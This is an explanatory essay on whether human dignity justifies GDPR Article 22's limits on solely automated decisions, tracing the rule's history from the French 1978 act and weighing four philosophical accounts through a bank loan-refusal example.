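# Human dignity as a ground for limiting automated decisions: trust in machine outputs and the loss of independent assessment

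## What are automated decisions, and what limits does the law place on them?

An automated decision is a decision about a person in which data processing determines the outcome, whether or not a human formally approves it. Banks make such decisions about credit, employers about job applications, and public authorities about welfare payments. The data protection scholar Lee Bygrave, in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, also counts the curation of social media feeds. Organisations automate because software is fast and consistent, and can handle a million cases about as easily as a thousand. In the European Union, the main legal limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law that has governed the handling of personal data there since May 2018.

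Under the regulation, the data subject is the person whose data an organisation processes and, here, the person about whom it decides. The controller is the organisation that determines why and how the data is processed and is legally responsible for the processing. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness or conduct. According to the British regulator's guidance, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* (ICO), profiling can form part of an automated decision. Each can also occur without the other. For example, a shop that sorts its customers into likely and unlikely buyers of garden furniture has profiled them without making any significant decision about them. An authority that issues fines directly from speed camera readings makes automated decisions without profiling anyone.

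Much software officially leaves the decision to a person. A decision support system gives that person a score, a ranking or a recommendation. For example, a program suggests a diagnosis and the doctor makes it. The same program can serve as decision support in one office and produce automated decisions in another, depending on how staff use its output.

### One refusal in three versions

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's software uses data such as her income, debts and payment history to compute a credit score, a number representing the estimated chance that she will repay. Her score falls below the bank's cut-off, so the bank turns her down.

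In version A no human takes part. The software compares the score with the cut-off and sends the refusal. In version B the software proposes a refusal and a clerk approves it within seconds, without opening the file. In version C the clerk sees the same score but examines the file and could decide otherwise. Suppose he also refuses, for reasons he could give, so that the applicant gets the same letter in all three versions.

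Version A is a solely automated decision, the legal category that Article 22 covers, because no human has real influence on the outcome. Version C is decision support working as intended. Version B would look the same as version C on the bank's organisation chart, but the score determines the outcome before the clerk handles the case, so the decision is automated even if the clerk signs it. Whether the law would also treat it as *solely* automated is harder to say.

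The credit score in front of the clerk is a statistical estimate based on how often past borrowers with similar data failed to pay. It contains no finding about why this applicant fell behind last March or whether she is likely to do so again. Bygrave stresses that machine-learning systems, which derive their own rules from example data, tend to pick out correlations rather than causes, and that even experts sometimes cannot interpret how they work. A clerk may therefore be unable to find out why a score is low.

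Bygrave also warns against treating every system as a black box. A simple decision tree is much easier to explain than a deep neural network. Many systems, including those that calculate benefits from fixed statutory rules, use no machine learning. American credit scoring was already hard to understand before the 1970s. Article 22 does not distinguish between these techniques, so it can apply to a short program that compares two numbers as readily as to a neural network.

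### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

The article is titled *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. Its first paragraph gives the data subject a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling counts as automated processing here.

A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights or legal position, as when an authority stops a housing benefit or a company cancels a contract. A refused loan arguably changes neither, since the applicant had no right to the money, but it can affect her just as badly. The second half of the test is meant for such cases. Recital 71 of the regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of what the rule covers. Reordering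 a newsfeed would rarely affect someone seriously enough to be covered.

So paragraph 1 covers version A but not version C. Whether it covers version B depends on how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, describes how the EU's data protection authorities answered this question in their 2017 guidelines. Under those guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and a controller cannot avoid the rule by involving a human only superficially.

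The wording of paragraph 1 also leaves unclear who has to act. People normally have to invoke a right themselves, and on that reading the bank could automate its refusals until somebody objected. Levitina reads the paragraph as a general prohibition despite its wording. The bank must then arrange a human review before the final decision, even if the applicant does nothing, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view in December 2023, in a case about a German credit agency. This reading matters most for people who never learn that a decision about them was automated, since they would be unlikely to know to object.

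Under the exceptions in paragraph 2, a controller may decide by machine alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. A bank would probably look to the contract exception first, because it has to judge the applicant's credit before it signs anything, though one can dispute whether it needs to do so without any human involvement. Authorisation by law suits public bodies better, and recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. Consent must be explicit, so the bank cannot infer it from the applicant having filled in an online form.

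Paragraph 3 requires a controller that relies on contract or consent to protect the data subject's rights and interests with suitable measures. At a minimum, the applicant in version A can demand human intervention from the bank, express her point of view, and contest the refusal. She might explain that the missed payments all date from a stay in hospital. Levitina observes that the text does not make clear whether a person or a program must hear such an objection. She argues that another automated system cannot logically have the final say on an automated decision, so a human reviewer is required in every case.

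That minimum does not apply to decisions authorised by a law. The law itself must set out suitable safeguards, so legislatures have some choice about what these are. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a public summary by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, is slightly imprecise in saying that the safeguards "may include" human intervention under any of the exceptions, because the regulation requires it for decisions based on contract or consent.

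Paragraph 4 narrows the exceptions again for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. A controller may base a solely automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have suitable safeguards in either case.

All of this assumes that the applicant knows how the decision was made. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require the controller to tell her that it uses solely automated decision-making and to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Levitina sees a gap in these rules, because a controller that reads them narrowly can take the view that a human took part, so Article 22 does not apply and it does not owe the applicant this information. The applicant in version B then could not easily find out that she was not in version C, and a regulator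 would struggle to detect a breach that nobody reported.

In *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) wrote that the GDPR article appears to offer stronger protection than its predecessor in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, but they were not convinced that it would have much practical impact on automated profiling.

The text may also change. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws in November 2025, and that the member states agreed their position in October 2026. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. The Commission wanted to rewrite paragraph 1 as a conditional permission. A compromise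 draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), words it as a right again and keeps the safeguards of human intervention, a chance for data subjects to give their view and a chance to contest the decision. But it would settle the dispute about the contract exception in the banks' favour, by allowing a controller to leave a decision to a machine even if a human could also have taken it. Until the institutions adopt a change, the 2016 wording applies.

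### Dignity, deference and review

In law, human dignity is the worth that every person has simply as a person. It means that others may not treat anyone as a mere thing, though accounts differ on what follows from that. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union lists it first, in Article 1: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, closely ties Article 22 to dignity, as a protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

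The remaining terms describe what people do with the machine's output. Independent assessment is a person's own examination of the case, which can reach a different result from the machine's. The clerk in version C makes one even though he agrees with the score, because he could have disagreed and he looked at enough of the file to know whether he should. Deference is accepting the machine's output in place of such an assessment, as the clerk in version B does. If he also signs the refusal, lawyers and critics call this rubber-stamping, which means formal approval without independent assessment.

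A clerk who has good evidence that the score predicts default better than he can may reasonably defer to it. Automation bias is narrower than deference, because it means relying on an automated output *more than its reliability warrants*. It can also affect a clerk who opens the file, since he may read everything in it in light of the score he has already seen. Levitina lists both excessive trust in automated systems and undue aversion to them among the failings of human reviewers.

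Human review, finally, is any examination of a machine's output by a person, and its timing matters in law. Prior review comes before the decision takes effect. The clerks in versions B and C both review at this stage, although only one of them does much, and a substantive prior review takes a decision outside Article 22. Later review comes after the data subject has challenged the decision. The applicant in version A can demand it under paragraph 3, but by then the refusal has already gone out, and she has to start the process herself. On Levitina's account, the requirements of the 2017 guidelines apply equally to both, so in either case the reviewer must have the power to change the result and must consider information other than the machine's output.

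One argument for limiting automated decisions starts from how people behave. Because a machine's judgment of a person looks objective, the people responsible for the decision tend to accept it without assessing the case themselves. The person judged then gets no independent assessment, even though human dignity requires one. The law should therefore limit automated decisions about people and ensure that the case is examined by a person who can decide otherwise.

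## Where did the argument come from?

The argument's two premises, one about deference and one about dignity, have different origins. The European Commission stated the first in 1992, when it explained a draft of the data protection directive. The second comes mostly from legal scholars who commented on the drafts and on the finished law. The rule that both premises now support is older than either and comes from France.

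### The French act of 1978

In *Digital Humanism*, Celeste and De Gregorio trace the rule to a 1976 French government bill on computing and freedoms. Article 2 barred courts and public authorities from relying solely on automated data processing for decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the data and the logic behind any processing that went against them.

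Both articles went into the data protection act of January 1978, but the legislature rewrote the first. Under section 2 of the act, a court may not base an assessment of someone's conduct on automated processing that describes the person's profile or personality, even if the judge also considers other things. Public authorities and private organisations may use such a profile as long as it is not the only basis for their decision. The 1976 bill had not covered decisions by private organisations, such as banks.

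The stricter rule for courts came from a parliamentary law committee, which reported in November 1977. In the passage that Celeste and De Gregorio quote, the committee wanted judicial decisions to remain "certainly fallible, but essentially human". It also held that people should not escape their responsibilities, above all the responsibility of judging one another. The committee conceded that judges make mistakes and still wanted a person to do the judging, so its argument was not about accuracy.

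That comes close to an argument from dignity, but the committee spoke of responsibility. Under Section 1 of the act, computing must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy, or individual and public freedoms. Of these, "human identity" is the closest to dignity. France's constitutional court did not recognise the dignity of the person as a constitutional principle until 1994. The special rule for courts is still part of French law, despite several rounds of amendment.

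### The Commission's reasons in 1990 and 1992

The first international instruments on data protection, the OECD's guidelines of 1980 and the Council of Europe's convention of 1981, did not adopt the French rule. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) lists two other national laws that contained such a rule before the 1995 directive, a Portuguese one of 1991 and a Spanish one of 1992. Celeste and De Gregorio's claim that no other country had one is therefore slightly too strong. Both laws came after the Commission's first proposal for a directive, in 1990, so neither can have been its model.

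The wording of that proposal also points to France. Article 14(2) gave people a right not to be subject to any official or private decision "involving an assessment of his conduct" if it was based solely on automatic processing "defining his profile or personality". The references to assessing conduct, to automatic processing as the sole basis, and to a profile or personality all come from section 2 of the French act. The Commission left out the French act's stricter rule for courts and turned a ban on certain decisions into a right of the person concerned.

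In a passage that Bygrave quotes, the European Commission's *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990) explains that the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in "participating in the making of decisions" that matter to them. The Commission feared that a powerful public or private institution would decide solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow", the image of the person in the institution's records, leaving the person no way to influence the result. The loan applicant whose refusal comes straight from the bank's software is in this position, because nobody asked her to explain her missed payments. She could make this complaint even if her score were perfectly accurate.

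Two years later the European Commission rewrote the proposal in response to the European Parliament's opinion and gave a different reason for the rule, by then Article 16. The *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992) begins its comments on the rule by warning that decision-makers' misuse of data processing "may become a major problem in future". It adds that the machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

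The Commission offered this premise about deference as a prediction. It cited no study of how officials or employers treated computer results, and it hedged every verb describing their behaviour. It then introduced the rule with "therefore", reasoning that because people may defer to computer results, nobody should have to accept an adverse decision based solely on automatic processing that defines a personality profile.

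The reasons given in 1990 and 1992 require different things. Suppose a bank clerk opens the file, thinks about it and refuses the loan without contacting the applicant. He has not abdicated his responsibilities, but the applicant has not participated. Conversely, an employer could invite every job applicant to submit a personal statement and then follow the software's ranking without reading the statements. The applicants would have had their say, in a sense, but nobody would have exercised judgment. A rule that serves both purposes has to give the person a hearing and give the decision to someone who thinks about it.

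The 1992 explanation also presupposes that a human is involved, since a machine's apparent objectivity can only mislead somebody who looks at the result. In the Commission's examples, that person is an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely because of his results in a computerised psychological evaluation, or who uses such software to rank candidates solely on a personality test. The Commission meant to prohibit "the strict application by the user of the results produced by the system". The clerk who signs the refusal without opening the file does something very close to this, although the rule itself covers only decisions based *solely* on automatic processing.

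The Commission accepted that data processing could help people decide, but wrote that "human judgment must have its place". It described a new paragraph that required the share of human judgment to be in proportion to the danger a fully computerised decision posed to the individual. The paragraph printed in the draft does not include this requirement, only exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

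The Commission had stressed unequal power in 1990, and it was still concerned about it in 1992, when it rejected Parliament's proposal to allow automated decisions whenever the person consented. It argued that a job-seeker and an employer are not on equal terms, so consent is not a sufficient safeguard in such cases.

### From Article 15 to Article 22

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) contains the rule in Article 15, which the GDPR replaced with Article 22. The rule's scope changed at every step.

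| Text | Decisions covered | Processing covered |
|---|---|---|
| French act, section 2 (1978) | Assessments of human conduct by courts, public authorities and private bodies | Describes the person's profile or personality |
| First proposal, Article 14(2) (1990) | Administrative or private decisions that assess conduct | Defines the person's profile or personality |
| Amended proposal, Article 16(1) (1992) | Administrative or private decisions that adversely affect the person | Defines a personality profile |
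| Directive, Article 15(1) (1995) | Any decision with legal or significant effects | Evaluates personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct |
| GDPR, Article 22(1) (2016) | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Any automated processing, including profiling |

Up to 1995, each version applied only when a machine evaluated something about the person. The Commission noted in 1992 that the rule does not cover a cash machine that refuses to pay out because the customer has exceeded his credit limit, since this defines no personality profile. Bygrave makes the same distinction for Article 15. The article does not apply when a bank automatically refuses cash because the account is empty, but it does apply when the bank bases its decision on an automated analysis of the customer's payment history, because that evaluates creditworthiness. In his summary, fully automated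 assessments of a person's character should not be the sole basis of decisions that significantly affect the person's interests.

Article 22 has largely lost this restriction. Profiling is now one kind of automated processing among others, which is why the British regulator can treat a fine issued straight from a speed camera as an automated decision. This matters for the argument from dignity because the law has moved towards covering simple calculations as well as judgments about a person. It is fairly easy to see why someone might feel degraded when a program judges her reliability, but harder when it subtracts one number from another.

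The right to know the reasoning has a similar history. Section 3 of the French act lets people know and dispute the data and logic used in processing when someone relies on the results against them. At Parliament's request, the Commission added a similar right to its 1992 draft. This became a right in the directive to know the "logic involved", and later the duties to inform in Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR.

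The directive also left open whether the rule was a right that people had to exercise or a prohibition that applied anyway. Bygrave reports that Norway treated it as a right and Belgium as a prohibition, and he thought both approaches were legally adequate. He did not expect much from the rule in practice because it applied only if all its conditions were met, and he compared it to a house of cards. He still wanted lawmakers to treat its principle as a core part of data protection law around the world.

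### How commentators brought in dignity

In the same article, Bygrave sets out the concerns behind Article 15, and he is more confident about some than others. He takes the first two from the Commission. The central one, which the Commission stated in 1990, is that automation reduces people's role in shaping important decisions about themselves. The second, which it raised in 1992, is that automation leads humans to accept the results automatically and to investigate and decide less.

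Bygrave infers the remaining concerns. He writes that one can "read into" the Commission's comments a worry that data shadows will usurp the authority of the actual person, even though they are thin and often misleading by comparison. He also infers a worry that this could alienate people and threaten their dignity.

In this argument, an organisation decides by data, the data image takes the place of the person, and that substitution offends human dignity. Deference to the machine's output contributes to the substitution, though the Commission did not spell out how. When the clerk approves the refusal without opening the file, he lets the score stand in for the applicant, which he was there to prevent.

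Bygrave had been firmer in a 1995 essay with Berg. They wrote that the interest in non-automated decisions rests not only on the possibility that machines make mistaken judgments, but also on a concern for personal integrity and, behind that, "ultimately a concern for human dignity". The two statements are compatible, because dignity can come last in the list from 2000 and still be the reason why the earlier items matter.

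In accounts published in 2019 and 2021, Bygrave puts the fear for human dignity first. The Commission's explanations from the 1990s had not changed, so the change in order reflects his view of which concern best justifies the rule, not new evidence of what the drafters were thinking. He now also appeals to "cognitive sovereignty", which is people's interest in understanding themselves and their surroundings. In his chapter on machine learning, he argues that scholars have neglected this interest and that it is vital to any claim that machine processes should be explicable.

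The choice of rationale has legal consequences, and Bygrave gave an example in 2000. Article 15 applied only to decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected the person. If the rule protects dignity, he argued, the insult of being judged by a machine might itself be a significant effect, at least where the person had no reason to expect it and the organisation had no good justification. Someone might then invoke the rule without having lost any money. He added that the person's sense of insult would count only if a considerable number of other people found it reasonable. If the rule only guards against careless decisions, it is much harder to treat the insult alone as a significant effect.

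### Does the drafting record mention dignity?

The Commission's 1992 document prints the old and new drafts side by side, with comments on each article. The word "dignity" does not appear in its reasons for Article 16, in the recitals of either draft, in either version of the rule, or in the 1990 passage about the data shadow.

Bygrave offers for comparison recital 2 of the directive, which says that data-processing systems "are designed to serve man" and must respect people's fundamental rights and freedoms. Celeste and De Gregorio also cite it when they discuss dignity. But its history makes it weak evidence. According to the European Commission, the recital came from Parliament's opinion and was meant to point out the *advantages* of automatic data processing, provided that the systems respected individual rights. The 1992 draft said that the systems serve "society", and the European Parliament's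 *Personal data protection* uses "the citizens" in its summary of the Council's 1995 position. The recital applies to all data processing, and nobody involved seems to have connected it with automated decisions in particular.

The published proposals are only part of the record, however. CIPIL, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, has compiled the directive's drafting documents, and those up to early 1994 alone fill more than 800 pages. Many are minutes of the Council working party in which the national governments negotiated the text, or notes from their delegations. A delegate may well have raised dignity there. The record supports the narrower claim that the Commission cited participation, responsibility and unequal power, but not dignity, when it explained the rule to the public.

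Dignity became more visible later. When the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it explained that the new article on profiling built on Article 15 and took account of a 2010 Council of Europe recommendation. In the preamble to that recommendation, the Council of Europe had warned that profiling without safeguards could severely damage human dignity. In 2018 it amended its data protection convention to add a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and a reference to human dignity in the preamble. The GDPR mentions human dignity in Article 88, on employees' data. Celeste and De Gregorio concede that Article 22 and recital 71 do not mention it.

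### Europe, America and "digital humanism"

Jones (2017), in *The Right to a Human in the Loop*, gives dignity a larger role than the drafting documents do. She compares how lawmakers in Europe and the United States have treated automation since the early days of data protection. Jones argues that European lawmakers created a right to human involvement to protect the dignity of the data subject, while United States law encouraged full automation because lawmakers valued computers as fair and objective. She attributes the difference to the political culture in which each body of law developed.

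Jones's comparison shows that people can draw opposite conclusions from the impression that machines are objective. In 1992, the Commission worried that officials would stop thinking because a machine's result looks objective. On Jones's account, Americans saw the same objectivity as a reason to rely on the machine.

Good evidence supports the contrast itself. In July 2000 the EU and the United States concluded the "safe harbor" agreement, which set conditions for sending personal data from Europe to American companies. The EU's data protection authorities had wanted it to include the principle of Article 15, but Bygrave notes that the final terms did not. He adds that the data protection bills then before the Canadian and Australian parliaments had no such provision either.

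It is less clear whether dignity explains the contrast. Germany is the obvious test, because its constitution opens with the inviolability of human dignity. In 1983 its constitutional court struck down parts of a census law and recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning control over one's own data. It based this right on the dignity article and the right to free development of one's personality. The court warned that authorities could combine records into a nearly complete personality profile which the person could not check. Yet Celeste and De Gregorio point out that the court did not address automated decisions, and Germany is not on Bygrave's list of countries with a rule before the directive. The rule came from France, where the legislature had argued about freedoms and responsibility. A shared European commitment to dignity may help explain why other countries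 accepted the rule in 1995, but it does not explain very well why the rule began in France.

Celeste and De Gregorio make the most ambitious claim for dignity. They find in the GDPR a "digital humanism", a view of society that places human beings and their dignity above machines, technology and economic efficiency. They start from the structure of Article 22, which they read as generally allowing automation because it is efficient and requiring a human only when a decision seriously affects someone. They infer that the law places something above efficiency, which they identify as respect for the uniqueness of each person. They write that even a machine that understood 99.9% of human nature would miss something, and that letting it decide alone would reduce a human life to digits. They connect this to the concentration camps, where the Nazis replaced people's names with serial numbers, and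 to the post-war constitutions that put dignity first in response.

The French ancestry of the rule is well documented. The structural point is also sound, but it shows only that the legislators valued something above efficiency. That could equally have been participation or responsibility, which the Commission itself suggested. Some of the discussion under the heading of dignity concerns mistakes and discrimination by algorithms, which are reasons to distrust only bad systems. The Commission did not mention the camps in the reasons it gave in 1992. Celeste and De Gregorio cite Jones for the claim that Article 22 aims to protect dignity, so the two studies do not support it independently.

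They call their method "constitutional archaeology" and say that the principles linking data protection rules to constitutional values are often implied, even unconscious. If so, the drafters' silence about dignity neither refutes nor supports their argument. They propose that courts and legislators now adopt a sentence from the 1947 constitution of Bremen, which says that the human being ranks above technology and machines, as a guide to reading Article 22 and writing further laws.

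## Why would deferring to a machine offend the dignity of the person judged?

Written out in steps, the argument from dignity runs as follows:

1. When a decision weighs heavily on a person, someone responsible for it owes that person an assessment of the case.
2. People who have a machine's output in front of them tend to defer to it.
3. The person judged then receives no such assessment.
4. Withholding the assessment violates the person's human dignity.
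5. The law should therefore limit such decisions.

Step 2 is a factual claim about how people behave, and evidence could refute it. Steps 1 and 4 are moral claims. Step 3 holds only when people do defer, and step 5 depends on the assumption that a legal limit would get more people a real assessment, which is doubtful if the reviewers defer too.

The argument best fits version B of the loan example, where the clerk signs the refusal without opening the file. Step 2 is unnecessary in version A, where the software refuses the applicant on its own, because nobody is there to defer and the bank has withheld the assessment by design. Both versions depend on steps 1 and 4.

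### What does the bank owe the applicant?

Recent writing often assumes step 1. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), which defends a "dignity-centric approach" to data, holds that organisations should not leave credit approval, healthcare, employment, criminal justice or access to essential services entirely to automated systems. It adds that people should be able to understand and challenge automated decisions, and that no algorithmic decision is free of values. These are good reasons for explanations and appeals, but they do not explain why a person has to look at the case before the bank sends its letter.

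People often have duties about how they decide even when they have no duty to reach a particular decision. An employer need not hire a particular candidate but still may not reject her because of her religion. This weakens the objection to step 1 that a bank has no duty to take care in refusing an applicant because it does not owe her a loan. The objection has more force for a private firm than for the state. An applicant whom one bank treats carelessly can try another, at least if the banks do not all use the same score, but she cannot apply for housing benefit anywhere else.

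A harder test is a case where the software *approves* the loan. Again nobody has assessed the case, so steps 1 and 4 imply that an instant approval violates her dignity, which hardly anyone believes. Bygrave thought it extremely doubtful that the 1995 directive's rule on automated decisions covered those with purely beneficial effects. The natural fix is to limit step 1 to decisions that go against the person, since someone who gets what she asked for has nothing to explain or contest. Step 1 then looks less like a general right to human attention and more like a duty to justify a refusal.

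Step 1 also doesn't specify what must be assessed. The people who built the score and chose the cut-off are responsible too, and they presumably thought a lot about applicants with missed payments, but they never thought about this particular applicant. The argument works only if she has a claim to an assessment of her own case, so an account of dignity has to explain why a careful judgment about people like her is not enough.

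### Four accounts and three questions

At least four accounts of dignity could support step 4, and three questions help distinguish them. Is the clerk's deference itself the wrong, or does it only lead to the wrong? Is version B worse than version A? And does the wrong disappear if the result is accurate, meaning that a careful and well-informed clerk would also have refused the loan?

| What dignity requires | Is deference itself the wrong? | Is version B worse than version A? | Does an accurate result remove the wrong? |
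|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treats her as a mere object | No, it is one cause | No | No |
| She can speak and gets an answer | Only if she has spoken | Only if the bank pretends to listen | No |
| She has a part in saying who she is | It is part of the wrong | No | Partly |
| Someone takes responsibility for judging her | Yes | Only on a narrow reading | Only if the clerk had good reason to trust the score |

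### Treating a person as a mere object

The first account comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that one must treat humanity "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". The word "simply" matters because Kant does not object to banks using borrowers to make money, or to borrowers using banks to buy houses, as long as each side also respects the other as a person with purposes of her own.

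In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, the international lawyer Ozlem Ulgen derives two requirements from Kant and applies them to software. Others must recognise human beings as agents who can reason, judge and choose, and must treat them in ways that do not diminish those capacities. One of Ulgen's examples is the use of algorithms to set students' grades when the 2020 pandemic prevented exams. The algorithms relied on past performance and averages, and Ulgen objects that they reduced individual students to "mere statistics". Students who had worked hard since their last marks had no way to show it.

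German constitutional law contains a similar ban, known as the object formula. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969) concerned the microcensus, a compulsory survey of one per cent of the population. A woman in Bavaria refused to answer its 60 questions, some of which were about her holidays, and the authorities fined her 100 marks. The court held that treating a person as a "mere object of the state" would violate human dignity, and that the state would do this if it forcibly registered and catalogued people's entire personality, even if it made the data anonymous.

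The court nevertheless upheld the holiday questions because they did not concern the intimate part of life and statisticians would process the answers anonymously. It added that people live in a community and have to put up with surveys that the state needs for planning.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) applied the same idea to computers. The court wanted clear conditions on data processing so that automation would not reduce the individual to "a mere information object". It again upheld most of the state's plan, subject to additional safeguards. It struck down the provisions that let authorities compare census returns with the civil registers and pass individual records to other public bodies for administrative purposes.

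These judgments help the applicant less than one might expect. Both concern what the state may find out about people. On the court's reasoning, cataloguing someone's whole personality would violate her dignity even if no official ever made a decision about her, so the violation does not depend on an official deferring to the catalogue. In both cases, the court also allowed the survey despite announcing a demanding principle.

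The court's reasoning also gives mixed support for objecting to credit scores. A history of missed payments is outward conduct, which the court treated as less sensitive than private life. But the court was less concerned about statistics because they were not supposed to have consequences for any particular person. A credit score begins as a statistic about past borrowers, but the bank uses it to act against one individual.

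Applying the object formula to decisions therefore requires going further than the court did, as Helbing does in his commentary on Article 22. The most plausible way is to say that the bank treats the applicant as an object if nothing she could say or show would make any difference. On that reading, versions A and B are equally bad, because the clerk's signature changes nothing for her. His deference is only how the wrong comes about in version B. The refusal still wrongs her even though it was correct, because the bank can reach the correct decision about someone while treating her as an object.

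But the Kantian formula forbids only treating someone as a *mere* object. If the bank refuses her automatically and then seriously considers her objection, what she says can still make a difference. The formula is therefore a strong argument against automated decisions that nobody can challenge, but a much weaker one against automated decisions in general.

### A standing to be heard and answered

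The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out in *Dignity and Rank* (2009) that dignity once meant high rank, which belonged to nobles and bishops. He suggests that modern societies extended high rank to everyone instead of abolishing rank, so each person now has a claim to much of the respect once owed to a duke.

One of Waldron's examples concerns credit. In 1606 officers stopped the Countess of Rutland's coach in London and arrested her over an alleged debt of a thousand pounds. The Star Chamber, an English royal court, held the arrest unlawful because of her dignity and because a countess was presumed to have enough land to cover her debts. An ordinary debtor would have stayed in prison. Waldron observes that the law now extends the countess's protection to all debtors.

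Another privilege of high rank was that others took one's word seriously. Waldron sees legal hearings as the modern form of this privilege, now extended to everyone. Both sides present evidence and arguments, and the tribunal has to respond to them when it gives its reasons. He writes that applying a norm to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view. A hearing respects people as "beings capable of explaining themselves".

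The loan applicant missed the payments while she was in hospital. On Waldron's account, the bank wrongs her if nobody listens to this explanation and answers it. If she has sent it in and the clerk follows the score without reading it, his deference is itself a wrong. If the bank never asked her for an explanation, his deference adds little to the bank's existing failure to hear her. In that case, version B is worse than version A only if the bank pretends to listen, for instance by writing that it has "carefully considered" her application. The bank still wrongs her if the score is accurate, just as a court may not skip the trial because the defendant is guilty.

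On this account, the applicant has not had a hearing in version C either if the clerk never contacts her. Version A could be better than version C if the bank gives her a real opportunity to object after the automatic refusal. So independent assessment is not sufficient for dignity as Waldron understands it, and it may not be necessary at the first stage. His account supports the rights in Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision better than it supports a ban on automated decisions.

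This argument also fits public authorities better than banks. Waldron is writing about law, and his hearings settle disputes about people's rights and responsibilities. An authority that stops someone's benefit because she has broken a condition is doing something similar, whereas a bank that declines to lend is mainly protecting its money. One could argue that a refusal by every bank affects a person as much as an official ruling does, but that requires an additional argument about private power. The European Commission offered one in 1990, when it worried about powerful private institutions.

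### Authorship of one's own identity

On the third account, the problem is the description of the applicant that the bank relies on. Bygrave, for example, fears that the "data shadow" will displace the actual person. In his chapter on machine learning, he adds that the rules on automated decisions are meant to keep human beings in the primary role in "constituting" themselves.

People become who they are partly through what they do next and how they make sense of what they did before. The applicant may have changed jobs since March, and she may regard her missed payments as an episode that is over. The bank's profile consists of her past record and the behaviour of borrowers who resemble her. The profile would not injure her if the clerk treated it as one description among several. But he defers to it, which makes it the only description that counts, so on this account his deference is part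 of the wrong. In version A, the bank gives the profile the same authority through a rule instead of a clerk, so neither version is worse than the other.

The Federal Constitutional Court argued in 1983 that people who cannot tell what others know about them will try not to attract attention, and may even stay away from political assemblies. The court did not mention credit scores, but they could have the same effect. An applicant who does not know what lowers her score might start to live in the way she guesses will raise it. The software would then have influenced who she is as well as how the bank sees her.

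But the court also stated the main objection to the account, which is that information about a person reflects social reality and does not belong to that person alone. Nobody defines her identity entirely by herself. Neighbours and employers form their own opinions of her, and a lender is surely entitled to do so before it hands over money. An applicant with large debts may sincerely see herself as reliable and still be a bad risk. The account can still support a more modest claim, that she should be able to correct and add to the bank's description of her before the bank uses it to decide something important.

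An accurate result removes part of the wrong. Bygrave objects partly that data shadows are thin and often misleading, and that objection no longer applies if the profile describes the applicant fairly. The rest of the objection still applies, because she had no part in making the profile. It also applies, though less strongly, in version C, because the clerk's file is also a collection of data about her, though a more detailed one.

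### The decider's own responsibility

Only the fourth account treats deference itself as the wrong. It goes back to the Commission's 1992 warning about decision-makers who abdicate their responsibilities. Ulgen puts the point in Kantian terms and treats automation bias as a loss of the decision-maker's own autonomy. On this view, people keep their autonomy if they can identify what moves them to act and can change it if they disagree with it, so a clerk who approves whatever appears on his screen and could not say why has lost his autonomy.

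Ulgen uses Kant's distinction between determinant and reflective judgment to explain what the clerk has given up. Determinant judgment means applying a rule one already has, while reflective judgment means starting with only the case and working out which rule or principle suits it. Suppose an official swears that a country's prisons must meet a list of requirements for prisoners' welfare. An algorithm could reproduce the list, Ulgen notes, but a judge still has to consider whether this defendant would suffer ill-treatment in this prison. More routinely, a system might automatically reject an application for a health test because the form is incomplete, when a person could have seen that the missing information did not matter.

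Responsibility is a safer basis for the argument than Ulgen's claim that algorithms cannot exercise reflective judgment, since current language models can often tell whether a gap in a form is important. A program may judge the missing information sensibly, but when it is wrong, nobody can reproach it or ask it to make amends.

A clerk who surrenders his judgment seems to injure his own dignity, but it is not obvious that he injures the applicant's. Ulgen believes that human judgment supports the dignity of both the person who exercises it and the person it affects, but the second claim needs a reason. The best reason is probably that the applicant is entitled to have someone answer to her for the decision, by telling her that he refused the loan and why. In version B the letter has a name at the bottom, but the clerk had no reason to refuse apart from the score. The French parliamentary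 committee of 1977 may have had something like this in mind when it spoke of a responsibility to judge one another.

The responsibility for refusals has to belong to the bank as well as the clerk. If the only wrong were the clerk's abdication, it would occur only in version B, and the bank could put things right by dismissing him and letting the software refuse people unaided, which cannot be correct. Managers who hand over all refusals to the software abdicate once on behalf of everyone. Version A is therefore at least as bad as version B, although version B adds the false impression that somebody has taken responsibility.

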